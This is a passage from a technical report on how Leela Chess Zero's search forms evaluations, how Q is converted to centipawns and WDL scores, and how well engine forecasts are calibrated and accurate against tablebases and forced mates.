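An unvisited move has no Q, so the program needs a placeholder. The Primer describes AlphaZero's as 0, the value of a draw. (On the 0-to-1 scale that AlphaZero's search reportedly used, a placeholder of 0 would have meant a loss.)

A fixed placeholder value for untried moves affects the search differently in good and bad positions. If every visited move has a Q of −0.8, an untried move with a placeholder of 0 looks far better, so the search tries nearly every legal move before it looks deeper at any. If the visited moves have a Q of 0.8, an untried move looks much worse, so the search mostly stays with the moves it has already visited.

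Leela avoids this by starting from the Q of the current position and subtracting a reduction. The reduction grows with the combined prior of the moves already visited, because the remaining moves have lower priors and are probably worse. Its default setting is 0.33. This rule, called first play urgency, comes from the Go engine Leela Zero. The forum thread *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* works through one of that engine's searches, in which all unvisited moves share one placeholder value that falls as the search continues.

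With either placeholder, a move with a very low prior can wait a long time. Let *g* be the difference between the best score in the position and the untried move's placeholder. The search first tries the move when its bonus exceeds *g*, which requires

$$N > \left(\frac{g}{c\,P(a)}\right)^2$$

With *g* = 0.35 and *c* = 1.75, a move with a prior of 1 percent gets its first visit after about 400 visits to the position, and a move with a prior of 0.1 percent after about 40,000. The slow growth of *c*, ignored here, lowers both numbers somewhat. Only visits to the position where the move is available count, so if that position is three moves deep in a side line, the whole search may need to be many times larger.

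Leela Chess Zero's developers write on its wiki that the engine is known to miss fairly shallow tactics for its level of play, and they attribute this to the way the search works. The most likely reason is that the search gives little attention to moves the policy rates as improbable. A short combination often starts with a move that looks absurd, such as giving up the queen, and a policy trained on ordinary games gives such moves little probability. An alpha-beta engine could also skip the move, but its search doesn't depend on a policy network's probability for it.

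Usually the prior isn't that low, and the search corrects the policy quickly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests this directly on 8,648 tactical puzzles in which the top choice of the T82 network's policy was wrong. In 97.0 percent of them, the value head gave better winning chances to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy's choice, as with move B above. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in its training games, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles.

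The choice of puzzles made this easier. The researchers kept only puzzles where the network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent, so once the search had tried the first move, the policy led it through the rest. A combination with two unlikely moves in a row would be much harder to find, because the search can reach the second only through the first, which it rarely visits.

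### Why the evaluation reacts late

When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the one with the highest Q. A move can have a high Q after very few visits. If the single visit to C in the example had returned 0.9 by mistake, that one network output would have given C the highest Q of the three moves. To get the most visits, a move has to keep a competitive average over many positions.

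The disadvantage is a delay. Suppose a move has had 100 visits worth 0.5 each, and visit 101 reaches a reply by the opponent that refutes it, with a value close to −1. The new average is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.5 - 1}{101} \approx 0.485$$

An alpha-beta search would change the move's value to −1 as soon as it found the refutation, but in Leela's search a single −1 barely changes Q, whether it is correct or mistaken.

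If the refutation is real, the refuting reply now has a Q near 1 for the opponent, while the other replies have about −0.5. Almost every later visit that selects the refuted move therefore selects the refutation next. Fifty such visits bring the refuted move's Q down to 0, and 200 bring it down to −0.5.

But at the root, the search turns to other moves as the refuted move's Q falls. Suppose another root move has a Q of 0.3 and 20 visits. If we ignore the exploration bonus, the refuted move drops below 0.3 after 16 visits to the refutation, when it has 116 visits in total. The search then turns to the other move, which needs 97 more visits to become the most visited. If time runs out first, the engine plays the refuted move, whose Q is still about 0.29. A bad move's Q can therefore stay fairly high because the search stopped visiting it.

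Leela's developers have tried to reduce this risk. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, a copy of the project's release notes, describes a time manager that extends the search when the most visited move isn't the one with the best estimated value. It became the default in version 0.27, but version 0.28 went back to the older time manager. Another setting stops the search early once no other move is likely to overtake the leading move in the time left.

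The search doesn't average results it has proved. If one of the moves in a position gives checkmate, Leela marks the position as won for the side to move. If all moves lead to proven losses or draws, it marks the position as lost or drawn. Since version 0.26, the program then corrects the evaluations of the positions above it in the search tree, as if the proven result had been there from the start. A refutation that ends in immediate checkmate therefore has its full effect on the evaluation at once. A refutation that wins a queen is still averaged, because its value of about −0.95 is an estimate. Before version 0.23, the search had no rule for using proven results when choosing its move, so Leela could find a checkmate and play some other good move.

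### What the moves-left head adds

When every sensible move wins, the values are all close to 1 and differ mostly by noise. The moves-left head's forecast of the remaining game length gives the search another way to choose. Leela adds a small bonus to the PUCT score of moves that shorten a win or prolong a loss. The bonus applies only when Q is above 0.8 or below −0.8, and the cap is 0.03, so it can decide between moves of nearly equal value but can't justify giving away a real part of the advantage. (The documentation lists the multiplier for the difference in game length as 0.00. This is presumably a rounded figure, as an exact zero would switch the bonus off.)

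The bonus is part of the selection score, and Leela's detailed output lists it separately from Q. It can still change the evaluation indirectly, because it affects which positions the search visits.

There is little published evidence of the head's effect. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that it didn't appear to add playing strength but did reduce Leela's "trolling" in endgames, presumably the shuffling that the developers had hoped to curb.

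### From Q to the number on the screen

Chess programs traditionally report evaluations in centipawns, and most graphical interfaces are designed for them, so Leela has to convert Q to centipawns. The score next to a line of moves is the converted Q of the line's first move, not the average at the root.

A 2020 post by Leela Chess Zero shows the output `cp 33 wdl 395 324 281`. The last three numbers are the chances of a win, draw and loss in thousandths. Q is the win chance minus the loss chance, or 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114, which the program displayed as 33 centipawns, about a third of a pawn. Other versions of Leela would have displayed a quite different centipawn score for the same Q.

 

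One early formula dates from March 2018. In the forum thread *Leela's pv score*, Karlson Pfannschmidt posted it from the program's code. With *w* = (*Q* + 1)/2 as the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula was

$$\text{cp} = -650\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{w} - 1\right)$$

According to a comment in the code, developers could tune the 650 to roughly match Stockfish's output once the two engines were of similar strength. Another user asked why Leela should report a score in pawns when it doesn't evaluate in pawns. Pfannschmidt replied that interfaces use the number to graph a game, and that even Stockfish calibrates its evaluation to look like traditional centipawns.

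Ttl, in *lc0 q to cp eval fitting*, lists three later formulas:

$$\text{cp} = 290.68\,\tan(1.5481\,Q)$$

$$\text{cp} = 111.7\,\tan(1.5621\,Q)$$

$$\text{cp} = \frac{295\,Q}{1 - 0.976953\,Q^{14}}$$

The first formula dates from 2018. Chess for All Ages' *Winning Percentage to Centipawns* (2019) quotes it from the explanations of two computer tournaments. It looks different there only because it uses the scale from 0 to 1. The second formula is in Leela's 2019 technical explanation. The third comes from the release notes for version 0.21.2 and replaced the second before the final release.

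| Q | March 2018 | Later in 2018 | 2019 wiki | Version 0.21.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.114 | 149 | 52 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 714 | 284 | 111 | 148 |
| 0.9 | 1,914 | 1,620 | 671 | 342 |

The 33 in the 2020 post fits the last column if the program rounds 33.6 down. The same forecast would have appeared as a pawn and a half in March 2018 and as a fifth of a pawn under the wiki formula. None of the formulas changes Q, so none is more correct about the position than the others.

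Ttl's code shows that the developers fitted Leela's centipawns to imitate Stockfish's, using only 17 games between the two engines. The code converts Leela's evaluations back to Q, groups the positions by Q, and measures how far each formula is from Stockfish's median evaluation in each group. Ecosyste.ms records another change in version 0.25, to suit the outputs of newer networks.

The conversion also stretches the scale unevenly. In *Long analysis of some opening positions*, Ajedrecista calculated that one percentage point of expected score is worth about 3.5 centipawns near equality under the wiki formula. Under the 0.21.2 formula, it is worth 5.9. Near a certain win, a tiny change in *Q* can add many pawns, because the last three formulas reach 128 pawns at *Q* = 1. In the forum thread *Knight equals 48 pawns?*, a user complained about absurd scores in positions with a missing piece.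 Under the later 2018 formula, 48 pawns corresponds to a *Q* of about 0.976, which the 0.21.2 formula would display as roughly 9 pawns.

The delay in the search looks even more harmless in centipawns. When the refutation in the earlier example lowers Q from 0.5 to 0.485, the score displayed under the 0.21.2 formula falls from 1.48 to 1.43 pawns.

Version 0.30 of Leela Chess Zero, from 2023, introduced a score called WDL_mu and made it the default. A score of +1.00 now means that White has a 50 percent chance of winning. According to the project, this is also roughly the value of one of White's centre pawns in the starting position. The new score depends on more than Q. Forecasts of 50/50/0 and 70/10/20 (win, draw and loss) both have a Q of 0.5, so every older formula gives them the same number of centipawns. Under WDL_mu, the first is exactly +1.00 and the second is higher.

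The developers say this makes Leela's evaluations directly comparable with Stockfish's, which follow the same convention. The units now match, but each engine's 50 percent is its own forecast, and sharing a unit doesn't make either forecast accurate. The notes for version 0.31.1 list a fix to make the score "work as intended". Networks without a WDL head still use centipawns.

Users can also display the evaluation as a percentage or as Q multiplied by 100, and an interface may print either as if it were pawns. In the thread with Ajedrecista's calculation, another user posted a Leela analysis of a well-known opening line that gave 12.a3 a value of +54.01. That is almost certainly an expected score of 54 percent, or a Q of 0.08, which the 0.21.2 formula would show as a quarter of a pawn. To compare evaluations from different versions or settings, it is safer to switch on the WDL output and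 subtract the loss probability from the win probability.

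## Calibration: whether the stated chances match results

Suppose Leela gives the side to move a 70 percent chance of winning. One game can't confirm or refute that forecast, but we can test such forecasts by collecting many positions with a 70 percent forecast. If the side to move goes on to win about 70 percent of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level.

An appendix to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the general definition: of all predictions made with probability *p*, a fraction *p* should turn out correct, for every *p* from 0 to 1. For a win forecast *r*, that means

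$$P(\text{win} \mid r = p) = p$$

and the same must hold for draws and losses. A value on the scale from −1 to 1 is calibrated if positions with value *v* have an average result of *v*. This is a weaker requirement. A network that forecasts 20/60/20 (win, draw, loss) for positions that actually end 30/40/30 has the right average result, 0, and the wrong draw chance.

### Testing for calibration

The standard test is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 20 percent and 20 to 40 percent, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the observed frequency. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The diagram usually comes with a histogram of the number of forecasts per bin, because the observed frequency is unreliable in bins with few forecasts.

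Here is an invented example with 1,000 positions, each from a different game.

| Forecast win chance | Positions | Average forecast | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 10% | 14% |
| 20–40% | 250 | 30% | 32% |
| 40–60% | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 66% |
| 80–100% | 100 | 90% | 84% |

This forecaster is overconfident, because its low forecasts are too low and its high forecasts are too high. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of positions in each bin, is 3.1 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, since chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 4 points in a bin of 100 games. The 6-point gap in the last row therefore isn't conclusive.

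The positions need to come from different games because all positions in a game share one result. If 8,000 positions come from 100 games, they contain only 100 results, and a diagram that treats them as 8,000 results will look far more precise than it is.

A forecaster can also pass this test without knowing any chess. The side to move won 361 of the 1,000 games in the example, so someone who forecasts a 36.1 percent chance of winning for every position gets a single point exactly on the diagram's diagonal. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for judging positions because it gives the same chance to a player who is a queen up and to one about to be checkmated.

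Squared error shows what is missing. Let *y* be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and let *o*(*p*) be the frequency of wins among positions with forecast *p*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(y) - \mathrm{Var}(o(p)) + \mathbb{E}[(p-o(p))^2]$$

The middle term measures how well the forecasts separate positions that are often won from positions that rarely are, and the last term is the calibration error. The constant forecaster scores 0 on both, so its squared error is the full variance, 0.231. If we treat every forecast in a bin as equal to the bin's average, the overconfident forecaster's squared error is 0.231 − 0.055 + 0.001 = 0.177. It is much better than the constant forecaster because its miscalibration adds only 0.001 to its error, while its ability to separate positions removes 0.055.

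Training pushes a value head towards calibration, because the loss is lowest when the output equals the average result of the training games. Training doesn't guarantee that Q, the evaluation after a search, is calibrated. The search finds better moves for the next few turns than the engine would have played in training, but it evaluates the resulting positions with network values learned from the training games. Q therefore estimates the result of a game in which the standard of play changes after the first few moves, which doesn't happen in real matches.

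### Calibrated for which games?

Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt*, from March 2024, lists the draw chances that Leela's networks give the starting position. They are about 0.43 for T74, 0.47 for T75 and T79, 0.62 for BT4, t2 and older T80 networks, and 0.65 for recent T80 networks. These names refer to individual networks or training runs. Older and recent T80 networks differ, so the forecast can change even within one run.

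At most one of these numbers can be right for any single set of games, but each could be right for the games its network was trained on. Those games differ in player strength and in how many random moves the engine made.

Human games vary just as much. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games* covers classical games from the past ten years between players rated above 2500. Players rated 2600 draw about 60 percent of their games with one another, and players rated 2750 about 67 percent. When a 2600 player has White against a 2500 player, the draw rate falls to 45 percent. When the stronger player has Black, it hardly falls for rating differences up to about 100 points. The paper's formula uses only the players' ratings and colours. For White at 2600 against Black at 2550, it gives 35.6 percent wins, 52.8 percent draws and 11.6 percent losses.

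Results differ again in engine matches. In the 100-game superfinal of TCEC's 21st season, Leela Chess Zero won 7 games, drew 74 and lost 19. Organizers of engine tournaments choose the openings, often to avoid draws, so even these results don't carry over to games from the starting position.

A win probability is incomplete unless we specify who is playing and under what conditions. If one group of players wins 70 percent of the time from certain positions and another group wins 55 percent of the time from the same positions, a fixed forecast can't be calibrated for both, even with more training on the same games.

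If the population were perfect players, every position would have a certain result, and a 70 percent chance could only mean that 70 percent of similar-looking positions are theoretical wins.

Notes on the University at Buffalo's computer science site describe the same difficulty for traditional engines. The curve that converts an evaluation in pawns into an expected score gets steeper or flatter with the players' rating. According to the notes, AlphaZero avoids this problem because it works towards a single level of play, its own. A club player doesn't play at that level, so AlphaZero's forecast may not match the player's own chances.

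### How Leela re-expresses a forecast

The rescaling that Leela introduced in 2023 tries to translate the forecast from one population to another. It starts by describing the three probabilities with two numbers. Imagine that each game from a position produces a final advantage for White, which varies from game to game around a centre *μ* with a spread *s*. White wins if the advantage ends above 1 and loses if it ends below −1, and anything in between is a draw. If the advantage follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails, then

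$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-\mu)/s}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+\mu)/s}}$$

To go the other way, let *A* = ln(1/*W* − 1) and *B* = ln(1/*L* − 1). The two equations become *A* = (1 − *μ*)/*s* and *B* = (1 + *μ*)/*s*, which gives

$$s = \frac{2}{A+B}, \qquad \mu = \frac{B-A}{A+B}$$

The forecast from the previous section has *W* = 0.395, *L* = 0.281 and a draw chance of 0.324. These values give *A* = 0.426 and *B* = 0.940, so the centre is about 0.38 and the spread about 1.46.

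Stronger players make fewer and smaller mistakes, so their games should vary less around the same centre. If we halve the spread to 0.73 and keep the centre at 0.38, the forecast becomes roughly 30 percent wins, 57 percent draws and 13 percent losses. Black's winning chances fall by more than half and White's by only a quarter. Rescaling therefore changes the expected result as well as the number of draws, with *W* − *L* rising from 0.114 to about 0.17.

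In *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, ChessEngineLab wanted a number for how easily either side could go wrong in a position. A Leela developer supplied the square of the spread, *s*, which the project was using for its own feature. Ajedrecista later noticed, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, that the expression matches an older model from BayesElo, a program for rating players. Another user in the thread, BeyondCritics, confirmed this by working through the inversion. In BayesElo's terms, White in the example has a rating advantage of about 45 points, and the draw margin is about 119 points. Dividing 45 by 119 gives the centre again.

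#### Setting the spread

The program needs to know how far to narrow or widen the spread. For a balanced position the centre is 0, and a draw chance *D* corresponds to a spread of

$$s = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}}$$

T74's draw chance of 0.43 gives a spread of 1.09, and recent T80 networks' draw chance of 0.65 gives a spread of 0.64. The user enters the network's draw chance as a reference, plus either a target draw chance or a rating from which the program estimates one. The program then applies the same factor to every position in the search, which is the ratio of the spreads for the reference and target draw chances.

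A wrong reference shifts all the forecasts. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler used 0.58, a figure he had read somewhere, with a t2 network. A Leela developer told him that 0.63 was the right value but that it shouldn't make a massive difference. By the formula above, a user who made this mistake and asked for 60 percent draws would get about 65 percent. Using 0.58 with T74 would be a serious error, giving about 45 percent.

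#### Adjusting for a weaker opponent

Leela can also adjust for a difference in the players' ratings, which chess programmers call contempt. This moves the centre in favour of the stronger player by a distance apparently proportional to *s*², which is why the developer's formula contained a square. It fits the developers' remark that the same rating difference has less effect when the user enters higher ratings, since stronger players have smaller spreads.

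ChessEngineLab compares a sharp position and a much quieter one, both of which Stockfish evaluates at about −0.5. In the sharp position, from a 2021 game between Caruana and Vachier-Lagrave, White is a piece and three pawns down, but Black has great trouble developing. Its *s*² is 1.8, against 0.14 for the quiet position. If Leela's centre is also −0.5 in both, White's win/draw/loss chances are about 25/35/41 in the sharp position and 2/77/21 in the quiet one. A rating advantage that raises the quiet position from −0.50 to −0.45 would raise the sharp one to about +0.14, so Leela would choose to enter the sharp position against a weaker opponent despite the missing piece.

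#### How well the adjustment works

In version 0.30, the developers based the adjustment on engine games from nearly decisive openings, where rating differences aren't comparable to those in ordinary chess. As a result, the user had to enter 2750 and 2550 to simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player. According to the 2024 post, the old model usually overestimated the rating difference, underestimated the accuracy of both players, and was unreasonable below 2200. Version 0.31 has a corrected model that accepts ratings down to 1500.

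Sadler's experience shows how large the error was. For a series of videos on opening ideas, he set up a 2700 player against a 2300 player with the effect reduced by half. According to the developers, this was roughly equivalent to 2300 against 1950 in the corrected version. A reader of his blog tried ratings of 1800 and 2200 with the same opening, and Leela moved its king from e1 to c2 via d2 and c3 between moves 5 and 8. Sadler thought version 0.31 would fix some of these problems.

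Even with correct ratings, the adjustment widens the spread by the same rule in every position, so it corrects for the players' average level of error but not for the difficulty of a particular win. It doesn't weaken the search, which still finds combinations far beyond the players' ability. If a position is winning only because of a six-move sacrifice, Leela will find the sacrifice and forecast a likely win, even in a game between two 1500-rated players who would never see it.

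The WDLEvalObjectivity setting controls whether the displayed chances include the adjustment, so users need to know its value to interpret them. At 0, the chances are meant to be realistic for the players entered. At 1, Leela still accounts for the weaker opponent when choosing moves but displays an evaluation without the adjustment.

### Stockfish fits its chances afterwards

Both engines now follow the convention that +1.00 means White has a 50 percent chance of winning. In the logistic model, White has this chance when the centre is 1, because *W* is then 1/(1 + *e*⁰) = 0.5 whatever the spread. Leela's WDL_mu score is named after this centre, so the example position would appear as about +0.38.

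Stockfish, by contrast, first computes a score in internal units that don't represent winning chances, then converts it to probabilities. To build the conversion, the developers collect games from the project's own test matches, most of which pit versions of Stockfish against each other, and count how often each score led to a win, draw or loss. For example, one entry in Stockfish's *WDL model* records 668,132 draws for positions at move 1, with 78 points of material on the board and a score of 35. A program fits a logistic curve to these counts, much like drawing a smooth line through a reliability diagram and relabelling the axis so that the forecasts match the results.

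The latest fit is in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a page from a site that tests Stockfish's development versions and reproduces the notes on each change. For positions with 58 points of material, the fitted spread is 0.199 pawns. The model has the same form as Leela's, with the displayed score *x* as the centre:

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-x)/0.199}}$$

Stockfish's curve gives White a 7.5 percent chance of winning at +0.50, 50 percent at +1.00 and 92.5 percent at +1.50. At 0.00 it gives a 98.7 percent chance of a draw. The spreads that Leela's networks imply for the starting position are 3 to 5.5 times as wide. This difference could arise even if both engines evaluated the position the same way, because Stockfish's curve describes strong engines playing their best moves, while Leela's networks were trained on much shorter searches with random moves mixed in.

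Stockfish's stated chances are fitted to game results, so they are roughly calibrated, at least for its own test games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) reports that the first version matched the results of a few million games rather closely, especially for win rates between 5 and 95 percent. That version also used the number of moves played. In the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, users pointed out that the move number is unknown for many positions people want to analyse, and one advised against using the probabilities for such positions. The current model uses the material on the board instead.

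The drawback is that Stockfish's model always gives the same chances to two positions with the same score and material. ChessEngineLab's sharp and quiet positions both score about −0.5, so the model can distinguish them only by material. Leela's WDL head forecasts many decisive games in the sharp position and mostly draws in the quiet one. Leela's forecasts could therefore be worse calibrated but still more informative, like those of the overconfident forecaster in the table. Testing this would require comparing both engines on the same games, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

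The fit goes out of date whenever the engine changes. After Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation, the developers refitted the curve to 10 million games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913*, 2021). Another update used 3.1 million games and raised the internal score that counts as one pawn from 377 to 385 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026). By September that score had fallen to 304, so an internal score of 304, which would have appeared as +0.79 in January, now appears as +1.00. These updates change only the display, not the moves Stockfish plays.

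The website Lichess converts Stockfish's centipawns with a much flatter curve, reportedly based on games between players rated about 2300:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\text{cp}}}-1\right)$$

Despite its name, the Lichess figure is closer to an expected score than to a chance of winning, because it gives 50 percent for an equal position where many games end in draws. At +1.00 it gives 59 percent, while Stockfish's own model gives an expected score of 75 percent, from half wins and half draws. The Lichess curve doesn't reach 75 percent until about +3.00. In the thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user asked which of the two curves was still valid. Both can be valid because they describe different players.

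The same formula has since been applied to games it was not made for. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play full games, uses it to measure how favourable a model's positions were and to count its blunders. *LLM CHESS* warns that the results can depend on Stockfish's settings. Caution is also needed because a language model that struggles to finish a won game will not convert an advantage the way a 2300-rated human does.

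### What has been measured

There appears to be no published reliability diagram for the value head of AlphaZero or Leela. Some papers on chess engines report a "calibration error", but the term can mean something else. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) calls its engine, Allie, skill-calibrated if it scores evenly against human players of every level. The researchers grouped games by the human's rating, compared that rating with the engine's performance, and found an average gap of 49 Elo and a maximum of 95. This shows that Allie adapts to its opponents, but it doesn't test whether Allie's forecasts match results.

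Braun's work on the $43 engine comes closest to a test of forecasts. To decide how to label games that reached the length limit, Braun played such games on to the end and compared the results with several estimates, using cross-entropy. Lower scores are better, and giving each result a one-third chance every time would score 1.10. On 2,282 positions from early in training, the search's forecast scored 0.756, against 0.851 for an estimate from material alone. On 1,144 later positions, the scores were 0.374 and 0.707. The searched evaluations therefore contain information about results, and clearly more than the material count does.

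It is harder to say how well calibrated they are. Braun attributes the advantage to calibration, because the search picked the right winner in more than 98 percent of decisive games in both sets. But cross-entropy, like squared error, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell positions apart, so the search may instead have been better at recognising which positions would be drawn. All the positions also come from games cut off at a limit. The two sets differ in both network and positions, so the improvement between them may partly reflect an easier second set.

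Braun's resignation check comes closer to a real calibration test, though only for nearly lost positions. In games where the engine is not allowed to resign, the program tries thresholds from −0.99 to −0.70 and records how often a game that crossed the threshold still ended in a draw or win. A game crosses the threshold when the evaluations of the root and the best move are both below it. Before using a threshold, the program requires at least 100 such games and 95 percent confidence that this error rate is no more than 2.5 percent. The measured rate still sometimes rose above 2.5 percent during training, and the program had to adjust the threshold as the network changed.

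A calibrated value of −0.90 would not be safe enough. If the side to move never wins, it corresponds to 90 percent losses and 10 percent draws, and those draws are four times the permitted error rate. The program measures the errors directly, so it doesn't need to assume that −0.90 is calibrated.

In Braun's engine, the stated chances probably don't match results, because Braun discounts distant results in the training targets. For a position 100 half-moves before a certain win, the target win chance is about 88 percent. A network that learned this target perfectly would forecast 88 percent for positions it always wins, which would be 12 percentage points off the diagonal on a reliability diagram. The search also applies its own discount of 1 percent per half-move.

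A proper test of Leela would need little new data, since the project has already collected billions of games. Detecting a 2-point error in forecasts near 50 percent takes about 2,500 games, so testing ten bins of forecasts would take about 25,000, with one position from each game. The games would have to come from a single training run and not have been used to train the network, and the result would hold only for games played the same way. Testing whether the forecasts suit tournament play or human opponents would mean repeating the count on those games.

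## Accuracy: how often the engine is wrong where the truth is known

Accuracy compares a move or an evaluation with the game-theoretic value, which is the same whoever plays, whereas calibration compares forecasts with results, which depend on the players. Positions whose value we know are hard to find. Tablebases supply millions of them, but only with a few pieces on the board. For positions with more pieces, testers have to rely on forced mates and composed puzzles.

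### Every position with three or four pieces

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) of the University of Alberta used complete tablebases to check the moves of Leela version 0.27 in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They took every legal position, counted mirror images once, and kept only won or drawn positions in which the player could make a mistake. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

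The researchers tested two snapshots of T60, a convolutional network. The weaker one had been updated only 60 times since its random start and had a self-play rating of 1717. The stronger one, rated 3062, was the best available in May 2021. Each snapshot first played the move its policy rated highest, then chose again after a search of 400 simulations. The researchers turned off a feature that abandons unpromising moves early, so that the search would behave like AlphaZero's.

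| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes: weak, policy only | Weak, with search | Strong, policy only | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen v bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v bare king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
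| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Total | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

The strong network's policy was wrong in 0.23 percent of the positions. With search, the rate fell to 0.0035 percent, or about one position in 29,000. The weak network's policy was wrong in 10 percent of the positions without search and 0.83 percent with it, so even with search it made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network did without. The quality of a search depends on the network outputs that guide it, and search helped the strong network more, cutting its mistakes by a factor of 67, compared with 12 for the weak one.

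More than half of the 714 remaining mistakes come from endings with one pawn on each side. There a single move often decides which pawn promotes first, or whether it promotes at all. Longer searches removed most of these mistakes. The error rates that Haque and colleagues give for 1,600 simulations imply about 50 mistakes in pawn against pawn, down from 423. In drawn queen endings they imply six mistakes at 400 simulations and still six at 1,600, so a longer search doesn't always help. (For pawn against queen and pawn against rook, the paper's separate rates for won and drawn positions conflict with its totals.)

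The researchers also sorted positions by "decision depth", or how far ahead the decision lies. For a won position, this is the number of half-moves to mate. For a drawn one, it is the longest mate that a losing move would allow. In queen against rook, the only policy mistakes that 400 simulations didn't correct were in deep positions. The policy alone did worst at depths with few positions, perhaps because such positions were also rare in training, though the researchers didn't count them in the self-play games. Draws in queen against rook fit this pattern. They are rare, and the policy went wrong in 2 percent of them, compared with 0.15 percent of the wins.

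These rates don't measure how often the engine errs in real games, because the study gives every legal position equal weight, including many that no sensible game would reach. It also judges each move separately, so it counts no mistakes when an engine shuffles its pieces in a won position until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule. Most importantly for this report, the study tests moves, not evaluations. Leela can choose a winning move while rating the position as nearly equal, and Haque and colleagues leave the accuracy of the value head for future work.

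### When policy and value disagree

Their four case studies do give some of the values. In each position, at least one move wins and a tempting alternative only draws. The table shows the strong network's prior for each move and its value for the resulting position, from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. The true values are 1 for the winning move and 0 for the drawing move.

| Position | Winning move | Prior | Value | Drawing move | Prior | Value | Simulations until Leela chooses the win |
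|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Qg1 | 9.7% | 0.348 | Qa1 | 10.7% | 0.007 | A few |
| B | Kd3 | 28.4% | 0.850 | Kc3 | 32.3% | 0.914 | About 12,000 |
| C | Kb5 | 7.3% | 0.271 | Kd6 | 7.0% | 0.283 | More than a small search |
| D | d4 | 35.6% | 0.105 | Kb3 | 34.8% | 0.146 | About 2,700 |

In position A, the policy slightly prefers the wrong move, Qa1, and the value head corrects it. The PUCT exploration bonus favours Qa1 throughout the search, but Qg1's value is 0.34 higher, which easily outweighs the bonus. The network's value for Qg1 is still 0.65 too low. To pick the right move, the engine only needs the values in the right order, so good moves are weak evidence that its evaluations are accurate.

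In Position B, the network wrongly rates Kc3, which only draws, at 0.914 and also wrongly gives it the highest prior. Kc3 has the best average value for the first 6,000 simulations. Kd3, which wins, then overtakes it, but Leela plays the most visited move, so Kd3 needs thousands more visits before Leela chooses it. Kd5 also wins, but it starts with a value of only 0.386, and the search continues to underrate it and never makes it a serious candidate.

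In C and D, the policy gives the winning move a higher prior than the drawing move, but by less than one percentage point, and the search at first picks the drawing move. The values of the two moves are also close, but they favour the drawing move by enough to mislead a short search. In C, the network evaluates positions further down the tree more accurately than the one directly after the move, and the search soon switches to the winning move.

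Position D shows how slowly this can happen. The PUCT score of d4 becomes the highest after about 1,500 simulations and stays there. At 2,200, the tree is deep enough to confirm the win, and the average value of d4 jumps. Leela switches to d4 only at 2,700. With a search of 1,600 simulations, twice what AlphaZero used per move in training, Leela would have chosen a move that gave up the win.

The value head caused the mistakes in B, C and D. The priors didn't cause them, since they gave the winning move about as much weight as the drawing move. More search corrected the mistakes because deeper positions were easier to judge. Haque and colleagues picked these positions because they were interesting, so we can't infer from the four cases what share of the 714 mistakes had the same cause.

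### Forced mates and a game of parity

A forced mate is as certain as a tablebase entry and can occur with any number of pieces. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) examined several such positions with a later T60 snapshot, number 611246.

In the first, White mates in two by sacrificing the queen on g8 and then mating with the knight on f7. The policy gave the immediate knight move 60.7 percent and the queen sacrifice 16.0 percent. The value head rated the sacrifice at 0.588 and the knight move at −0.276. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 nodes and found the mate after 15. As in position A, the prior was wrong, the values were in the right order, and the search corrected the prior almost immediately. But 0.588 is much too low for such an easy position, one move from checkmate.

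#### Counting moves as in Nim

The paper is mainly about Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple calculation in binary arithmetic identifies the winner of any position, using parity (whether certain counts are odd or even).

Parity is hard for neural networks to learn because partial information is useless. If one heap in Nim is hidden, we can't tell from the others who is winning. In chess, by contrast, seeing that White is a queen ahead on half the board is a useful clue. Zhou and Riis also cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels in the training data can reduce a network's performance on parity to guessing, and self-play produces wrong labels whenever the players make mistakes. Their AlphaZero-style program could handle only boards with fewer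 than ten heaps. On larger boards, its value output was no better than chance.

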